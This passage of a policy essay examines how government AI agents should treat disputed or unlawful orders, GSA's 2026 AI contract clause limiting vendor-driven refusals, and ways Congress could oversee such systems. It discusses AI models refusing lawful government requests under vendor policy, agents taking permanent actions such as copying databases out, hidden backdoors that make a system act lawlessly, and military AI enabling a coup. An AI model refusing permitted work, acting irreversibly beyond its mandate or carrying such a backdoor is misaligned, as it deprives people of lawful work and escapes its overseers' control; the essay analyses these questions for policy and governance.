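The false deaths are an easy case because the agency's own lawyers thought the entries were illegal. Cases are much harder when the president's lawyers say an order is lawful and others disagree. In February 2025, Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat the president's and attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. An AI agent that followed this rule would refuse an unlawful order from a junior official but might accept the same order from the president. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Justice Department's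 Office of Legal Counsel so that biased opinions can't be used to approve harmful uses of AI.

If the agent relied on its own reading of the law instead, its developers would gain great influence over the government, because their training would have shaped that reading. A company could end up blocking a policy that voters had chosen and the courts would have upheld.

The courts are the best authority where they have ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design government AI to comply with court orders automatically. The AI would have to check that an order was genuine and still in force. It would also have to decide what a vaguely worded order covered when the administration read it narrowly, which would be harder. Often there would be no order to follow. The ruling on the humanities grants came more than a year after the cancellations, and an AI agent could have sent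 all the termination letters in minutes.

A workable rule would probably combine these approaches. The agent would obey court orders and refuse clear violations of the law. When the legality of an action was disputed, it would proceed if a court could later reverse the action, and keep a full record. It would wait for an independent review before doing anything permanent, such as copying a database to an outside server. Cancelling a grant can also have permanent effects, since a museum that closes for lack of money may never reopen. Someone would have to decide which actions count as permanent, and a president would want that person to be loyal.

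### The GSA contract clause and the power of vendors

Until Congress or the courts settle such questions, AI companies' policies may determine what a government model refuses to do. In March 2026 GSA, which buys software for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would have sharply limited the effect of those policies. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts concluded in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the clause would override vendors' safety policies.

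GSA's concern was reasonable. An unelected AI company that can refuse lawful requests can obstruct the government much as an official can, but in every agency that uses its model. But if an agency has replaced the officials who might have refused an unlawful order, the vendor's policy may be the only limit left. A law passed by Congress requiring government AI to follow the law would be better than letting the vendor or the president choose the limits alone. The March draft might even have allowed a refusal based on the law, because such a refusal would not be discretionary.

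GSA retreated from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence in a second draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It then issued a final version as a "class deviation", a change to its buying rules that it can make without a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment but has not set a date. It also planned to add the clause in November to the standing contracts through which agencies buy many commercial products, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

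The final version of the clause still overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, and the government can suspend a model at any time. Will mentions no ban on refusals in this version. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase a model's bias or weaken its safety limits. This partly addresses Schneier and Sanders' worry that a company could change a model's behaviour without officials noticing, though the notice does not go to Congress or the public.

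The clause would have done little to restrain DOGE. It covers AI that the government buys, so it would probably not have applied to the free copy of Llama 2 that DOGE reportedly ran on its own machines. It also places duties on the company that supplies a model, but someone working for the government gave the Veterans Affairs tool its worst instructions.

### Oversight by Congress

Congress could set stricter conditions, because agencies need its money to buy AI. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring Congress to approve each system for a particular function, so that an agency could not buy a model to summarise letters and then use it to decide benefit claims. They also ask how Congress could check that a system had no hidden "backdoor" that would make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. Members would need a lot of technical help, and Rozenshtein suggests reviving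 the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. But control over purchases doesn't cover software that agencies get for free or write themselves.

Government AI could also report directly to Congress, which would then depend less on whistleblowers such as Charles Borges. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could alert Congress to apparent abuses, send committees updates in real time or answer subpoenas automatically. A more modest version would use a separate AI system to audit the agency's system without revealing sensitive information. Officials who knew that a system reported on them might do their most questionable work elsewhere, as McDonald and Nathan Cavanaugh did when they used Signal. The reports would also achieve little if they went only to committee leaders from the president's party.

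Davidson and colleagues' report for Forethought recommends a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The rule against partisan use addresses the kind of political sorting DOGE did with the humanities grants, but its effect depends on who defines "partisan". GSA's March draft of its clause demanded neutral AI and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. Justin Fox could have defended his use of ChatGPT on much the same grounds. GSA removed most of this language from the final version.

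Rozenshtein would also create an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems. He acknowledges that the agencies an inspector general oversees can gain too much influence over the office. Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general is an even stronger reason to doubt that the office would stay independent. Trahan's staff would put a privacy watchdog inside Congress, where the president could not dismiss its head. The watchdog could publish legal opinions but could not give agencies orders, a limit meant to keep it within the Constitution.

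A more basic obstacle, as Rozenshtein himself points out, is that the president can veto any law limiting presidential use of AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the law passes anyway, the president's own officials carry it out and can interpret it narrowly. Congress can discourage a veto by attaching limits to a spending bill that the president needs, but such limits usually last only a year. Presidents do sometimes accept lasting limits. Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on the last day of 1974, less than five months after Watergate had forced Richard Nixon to resign.
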